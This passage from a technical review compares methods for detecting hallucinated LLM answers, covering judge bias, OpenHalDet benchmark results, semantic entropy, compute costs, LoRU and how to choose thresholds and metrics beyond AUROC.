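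Comparing two judges may not reveal these errors. Janiak and colleagues checked GPT-4o mini against the larger GPT-4.1 and found kappas of 0.883 on NQ-Open, 0.854 on SQuAD and 0.939 on TriviaQA. Both models come from OpenAI, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes. The researchers did find a problem with TruthfulQA, where the kappa was only 0.714, and they left that dataset out of their main analysis.

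Judges also show slight length effects. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* found a correlation of 0.173 between an external LLM judge's errors and the length of the text, while no feature it examined had a correlation above 0.091 with the errors of its own detector. The correlation with length is weak, accounting for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the judge's errors. The judge in that study served as a rival detector, so a judge given a reference answer may behave differently.

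Using a judge from a different model family than the detector should reduce the overlap in their errors, and human labels on a sample can show how much overlap remains. Researchers can also use such a sample to correct the judge's results, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that using one correction for several models can reverse a comparison between them.

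Suppose model A gets 70 per cent of its answers right and model B gets 75 per cent. The judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of A's right answers and 20 per cent of B's, perhaps because B's phrasing is unusual, and it accepts no wrong answers. The measured accuracies are then 66.5 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. Dividing both by 0.95, the correction that fits A, gives 70 per cent for A and about 63 per cent for B, so the worse model still appears better by about 7 percentage points. B needs its own correction, which requires checking some of its answers by hand. Fiedler found such a reversal in data from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

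## How the methods compare when answers are graded by meaning

A fair comparison runs every detector on the same answers, labeled by a grader that judges meaning. Word overlap with a reference can't be included because it requires the correct answer, but lexical similarity, which measures word overlap between sampled answers, can be compared with semantic entropy, perplexity and probes.

Li and colleagues built OpenHalDet to make this kind of comparison. They ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, mainly with four open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The models wrote their own answers, and GPT-4o mini graded them. All the sampling methods used the same five extra answers to each question. The trained detectors learned from 60 per cent of each dataset, and another 20 per cent was used for testing.

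### Results by task

These are AUROCs averaged over the four models. The first column covers eight question-answering datasets.

| Detector | Questions | RAGTruth | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
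| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

MIND is a small neural network that takes as input the language model's activations at the last token of an answer and their average over the whole answer. Its original version needed no correctness labels, but Li and colleagues trained it on labels from GPT-4o mini.

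The two probes come first or close to first on every task except code, where P(True) leads and MIND ranks lower. No detector does well on summaries. Access to activations doesn't guarantee better detection than text alone. On Llama 3.2 3B, CCS, which searches the activations for a direction that separates true from false without training on labels, averaged 0.57 over all tasks, while lexical similarity, which needs only text, averaged 0.69.

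The test also suits probes unusually well, because they were trained on questions from the same dataset, answers from the same model and labels from the same judge. Deng and colleagues removed the advantage of a shared model by training probes on two families of models and testing them on a third, and SAPLMA's average AUROC dropped to between 0.51 and 0.52. Their own detector, CHORD, uses relations between activations instead of the raw values, and reached 0.79 to 0.83 on six Llama and Qwen models it had not been trained on. An ordinary probe will probably need newly labeled answers and retraining whenever the model changes.

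Simple methods are most competitive on trivia. On TriviaQA, SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.86 over the four models, compared with 0.87 for SAPLMA and 0.88 for MIND, and perplexity averaged 0.82. On TruthfulQA, where models often repeat misconceptions, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.67, compared with 0.77 for MIND.

Model size may also change how the methods rank. When Li and colleagues ran seven of the datasets with Llama 3.3 70B, stated confidence averaged 0.71, ahead of every method based on sampled answers (0.62 to 0.67). Perplexity averaged 0.72, P(True) 0.74 and MIND 0.80. Their general conclusion that self-reported confidence aligns poorly with truth fits the smaller models better than this one. Sampling methods would plausibly do worse relative to the others as models grow, since larger models make fewer errors that vary between samples. But this evidence comes from one model, and OpenHalDet includes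 no commercial models.

### Why semantic entropy did so badly

Semantic entropy came last or second to last on five of the six tasks, and behind lexical similarity on five of them. This is the opposite of what Kuhn and colleagues found on TriviaQA, and also of what Deng and colleagues found. The two recent studies used some of the same models and datasets, so their AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B can be set side by side:

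| Detector | TriviaQA, Li | TriviaQA, Deng | GSM8K, Li | GSM8K, Deng |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.831 | 0.645 | 0.685 | 0.654 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.825 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.791 | 0.701 | 0.503 | 0.711 |

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, semantic entropy was no better than guessing in one study and the best of the three methods in the other. Li and colleagues exclude abstentions and Deng and colleagues count them as truthful, but that probably can't explain a gap of 0.2, because models seldom decline to answer maths problems.

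A more likely cause is how Li and colleagues weight the sampled answers. They turn each answer's log-likelihood into a weight, and their description suggests that they use the total for the whole answer, not an average per token. If two sampled answers disagree and have totals of −20 and −25, their weights are 0.993 and 0.007, and the entropy is 0.04 nats. Equal weights would give 0.69 nats. Totals differ most between long answers, such as worked maths solutions, so one sample would usually get nearly all the weight, and the entropy would be low even when the answers disagree. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by adjusting for length.

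If this explanation is right, OpenHalDet's result is evidence against one implementation of semantic entropy, but only weak evidence against the method itself. Either way, two careful benchmarks give conflicting results on whether grouping answers by meaning works better than counting shared words, so a single table of results is not enough to choose between them.

### How large the gaps are beside the error bars

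For ten of the detectors, Li and colleagues report 95 per cent intervals on Llama 3.2 3B. They are narrow on TriviaQA and very wide on HumanEval, a set of programming problems:

| Detector | TriviaQA (1,964 answers) | TruthfulQA (154) | HumanEval (33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 (0.72–0.76) | 0.59 (0.51–0.67) | 0.57 (0.50–0.63) |
| Lexical similarity | 0.83 (0.81–0.84) | 0.62 (0.53–0.70) | 0.73 (0.54–0.89) |
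| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.85 (0.83–0.86) | 0.66 (0.57–0.76) | 0.53 (0.31–0.76) |
| Perplexity | 0.83 (0.81–0.85) | 0.56 (0.46–0.64) | 0.53 (0.30–0.77) |
| P(True) | 0.76 (0.74–0.78) | 0.59 (0.50–0.68) | 0.87 (0.73–0.97) |
| MIND | 0.86 (0.85–0.88) | 0.75 (0.67–0.82) | 0.68 (0.45–0.87) |

On TriviaQA, lexical similarity, perplexity and SelfCheckGPT are too close to rank with confidence, while stated confidence and P(True) do clearly worse. On TruthfulQA, MIND's lead over perplexity is too large to attribute to the choice of questions, but most of the other differences could be chance. The HumanEval results give little basis for ranking the methods. Detectors with overlapping intervals may still differ, because they scored the same answers and a paired test would be more sensitive. However, the intervals account only for the choice of test questions, and retraining a probe or drawing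 new samples would add variation.

Li and colleagues' evaluation also inflates the results of the weakest detectors, because it uses the test answers to decide which direction of each score means "hallucinated". A detector with an AUROC of 0.40 therefore appears in their tables as 0.60, and nothing can fall below 0.50. On HumanEval, random guessing would average about 0.59 under this rule. Cherif found this kind of reversal in three of six methods, which gave higher risk scores to correct answers than to wrong ones on small models. A user who flagged high scores, as the method prescribes, would then do worse than guessing.

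### What the scores cost

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama 3.2 3B, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Perplexity and SAPLMA took about 5 seconds per dataset, stated confidence took 11 seconds, and P(True) took 174. Lexical similarity, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy each took between 435 and 444 seconds, almost all of it spent generating the five extra answers. Comparing those answers by counting shared words instead of running an entailment model therefore saves little time.

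Two of the timings may be misleading. P(True) was slow because the model wrote an average of 68 tokens before or with its verdict. The original method reads the probability of a single token, so it should be much faster. SAR, a sampling method that weights answers by their similarity, is listed at 5.1 seconds, but it needs the same five extra answers, so this figure must leave out the sampling.

Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) also found that scores needing little computation do well, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. LM-Polygraph is software that runs many uncertainty methods under the same conditions, and the benchmark covers eleven tasks in question answering, translation, summarisation and fact-checking. They rate sequence probability, perplexity and token entropy as low in computation and sampling methods as high,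 and note that the low-computation group often performs on par with more demanding methods. Similarly, in OpenHalDet, perplexity beat lexical similarity on four of the six tasks with about a hundredth of the computation.

### Long reasoning and LoRU

When a model reasons for hundreds of tokens before it answers, a detector has to combine hundreds of uncertainty values into one score. Averaging them may hide the few that matter. *LoRU* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking each token's uncertainty against that of the 20 tokens before it. An entropy of 0.5 gets the top rank if the earlier values are all lower and the bottom rank if they are all higher. One version of the method divides the answer into blocks of 20 tokens, takes the top-ranked token from each block and averages those tokens' original uncertainties. Another scores the answer by a single stretch of five tokens, and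 a third gives more weight to sentences with high ranks.

Ranking is used because context changes a model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer in 1,042 two-step chains with and without the preceding reasoning. In 64 per cent of the chains, the reasoning raised the model's confidence in the answer, and the rise was about as large when the first step was wrong as when it was right.

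The tests of LoRU used three models on competition maths, four-step factual questions from MuSiQue and research questions from DeepSearchQA. LoRU raised the AUROC in 50 of 65 cases, or 76.9 per cent. But that figure uses the best version of LoRU in each case, which a user couldn't know in advance. If each version independently had an even chance of beating the original score, the best of two would beat it 75 per cent of the time and the best of three 88 per cent. The versions aren't independent, so the rates expected by chance are somewhat lower, but 76.9 per cent is still weak evidence that LoRU helps. The evidence is stronger on MuSiQue, where the version with blocks raised the AUROC in 14 of 15 comparisons.

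Even on MuSiQue, the gains start from a low base. Nearly all the AUROCs there, with or without LoRU, lie between 0.38 and 0.56. In a separate test over nine combinations of model and dataset, the plain average of token entropy outperformed the five-token version of LoRU, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.54 (95 per cent interval for the difference, 0.03 to 0.13).

LoRU's grader checks for an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles, rather than comparing meanings. The prompt tells the model to put its final answer on a separate line, and the grader checks only that line. Exact matching works for the maths problems, whose answers are whole numbers. For MuSiQue, Zhang and colleagues dropped 42 of 500 questions, partly because a correct answer could differ from the reference, for instance by naming a district instead of its city. Because only the final line is graded,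 long reasoning doesn't lower the score as it would under ROUGE-L, but an unlisted synonym still counts as an error. The paper doesn't compare LoRU with semantic entropy, lexical similarity or probes, so LoRU can't be placed in the rankings above.

### Choosing a method by what is available

When an answer key is available, the task is grading and needs no uncertainty score. An LLM judge with a written criterion, checked against some human labels, is the best general choice. Exact match is enough when the answer has a fixed form, such as a whole number or an option letter. ROUGE-L can serve as a quick first pass on short answers if a judge then reviews every answer it rejects.

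Outside users of a commercial model often get only its text. Stated confidence takes the least computation, and the 70B results suggest that it is worth testing on a large model before sampling more answers. If the model gives nearly every answer the same confidence score, the next step is to draw about five more answers and use an entailment model to check whether they contradict the first. On the four smaller models, this version of SelfCheckGPT did better than lexical similarity on questions, RAGTruth and summaries, with almost the same amount of computation. Lexical similarity did better on maths and code, and the two were about level on tool calls.

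Perplexity takes almost no extra computation when token probabilities are available, so it is a sensible baseline. P(True) did better than perplexity on questions, summaries, maths and code, but worse on RAGTruth and tool calls. Trained probes gave the best results overall and are the better choice for someone who can also read the model's activations and has a few hundred graded answers. The probe should be trained on answers from the same model to the kind of questions it will be used on, with labels from a judge model or a person rather than ROUGE-L.

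When an answer is supposed to come from a source document, the first check should compare the answer with the document. None of OpenHalDet's detectors makes this comparison, and the best averaged 0.75 on questions from RAGTruth. In tests by Wenbo Chen and colleagues, the detectors that used the source passage did better, though on different answers. Uncertainty can still help as a second check, for example when the document is ambiguous.

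Sampling won't help detect errors that the model repeats from sample to sample. Where these errors matter, the choice is between a probe, a second model from another family, and looking the answer up.

### Setting a threshold

To choose a threshold, a user needs a sample of real answers with reliable labels:

1. Collect answers from the system as people will use it, and have people or a tested judge grade them.
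2. Sort the answers by uncertainty.
3. For each possible threshold, count the errors caught, the correct answers flagged by mistake and the errors left among the rest.
4. Pick the threshold that meets a target, such as an error rate below 5 per cent or at most 200 reviews a day.
5. Check the result on graded answers that played no part in the choice.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a threshold flags 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 20 per cent of the right ones. It flags 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones, 240 in all. The remaining 760 answers include 40 wrong ones, an error rate of 5.3 per cent, down from 10 per cent in the full sample. The true rate could plausibly be between about 4 and 7 per cent, so a sample of this size can't guarantee that the rate meets a 5 per cent target.

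Showing users only the answers below the threshold is called selective answering. For the remaining questions, the system can decline to answer, look up the answer, or pass the question to a person, as Vashurin and colleagues suggest for fields such as healthcare, where errors have serious consequences. In the example, the system answers 76 per cent of questions itself and roughly halves its error rate.

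Some products show a confidence figure instead of hiding answers. A raw uncertainty score, such as a perplexity of 1.4, means nothing to most users, so Vashurin and colleagues use a sample of graded answers to convert it into a confidence figure. One of their methods sorts the sample into bins by uncertainty and gives each new answer the average quality of its bin. If 90 of the 100 sample answers in a bin were right, a new answer in that bin gets a confidence of 90 per cent. All answers in a bin get the same figure, so their ranking by uncertainty within the bin is lost. The figure also depends on the grader. If ROUGE-L marked half of the correct answers wrong for being too long, the confidence shown to users would be far too low.

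A threshold can stop working when the model, the prompt or the mix of questions changes, so it needs rechecking after each change. Robustness therefore matters as well as average accuracy. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) assesses uncertainty methods on both.

### Why AUROC alone does not settle usefulness

AUROC doesn't depend on how many answers are wrong, but the value of a flag does. Here is the same detector at the same threshold, with 1,000 answers from three models of different accuracy:

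| Wrong answers | Flagged | Share of flagged answers that are wrong | Error rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 208 | 6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 240 | 25% | 5.3% |
| 400 | 360 | 67% | 25.0% |

With the most accurate model, a reviewer would read about 17 flagged answers to find one error. With the least accurate model, two-thirds of the flagged answers are wrong, but so are a quarter of the unflagged ones.

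Two detectors with the same AUROC can also be good at different things. If 100 of 1,000 answers are again wrong, detector A might identify 50 of the wrong answers with certainty and give the other 950 answers the same score, while detector B identifies 450 of the right answers with certainty and gives the other 550 the same score. Both have an AUROC of 0.75.

If a team can review only 50 answers, it would find 50 errors using A but about nine using B, because with B it would have to pick at random from 550 uncertain answers. If a hospital wants to show only answers that are sure to be right, it can use B to select 450 with no errors. A can't provide such a group, because its remaining 950 answers include 50 errors and it gives no way to separate them from the correct ones.

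The prediction rejection ratio, which Zhang and colleagues report alongside AUROC, suits selective answering better. It is calculated by removing the riskiest answers step by step and tracking the accuracy of those that remain. Removing answers at random gives 0, and removing every wrong answer first gives 100. Averaged over all amounts of removal, A scores 49 and B scores 69, although their AUROCs are equal. The ratio still averages over thresholds that a user may never choose, so results at the planned threshold are more informative.

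Whether a detector is worth using also depends on the costs of reviews and missed errors. Suppose a review costs £2, a missed error costs £20 and the reviewer recognises every error. In the example with 100 wrong answers, 240 reviews cost £480 and prevent £1,200 of damage. With 20 wrong answers, the same detector leads to 208 reviews, which cost £416 and prevent only £240 of damage.
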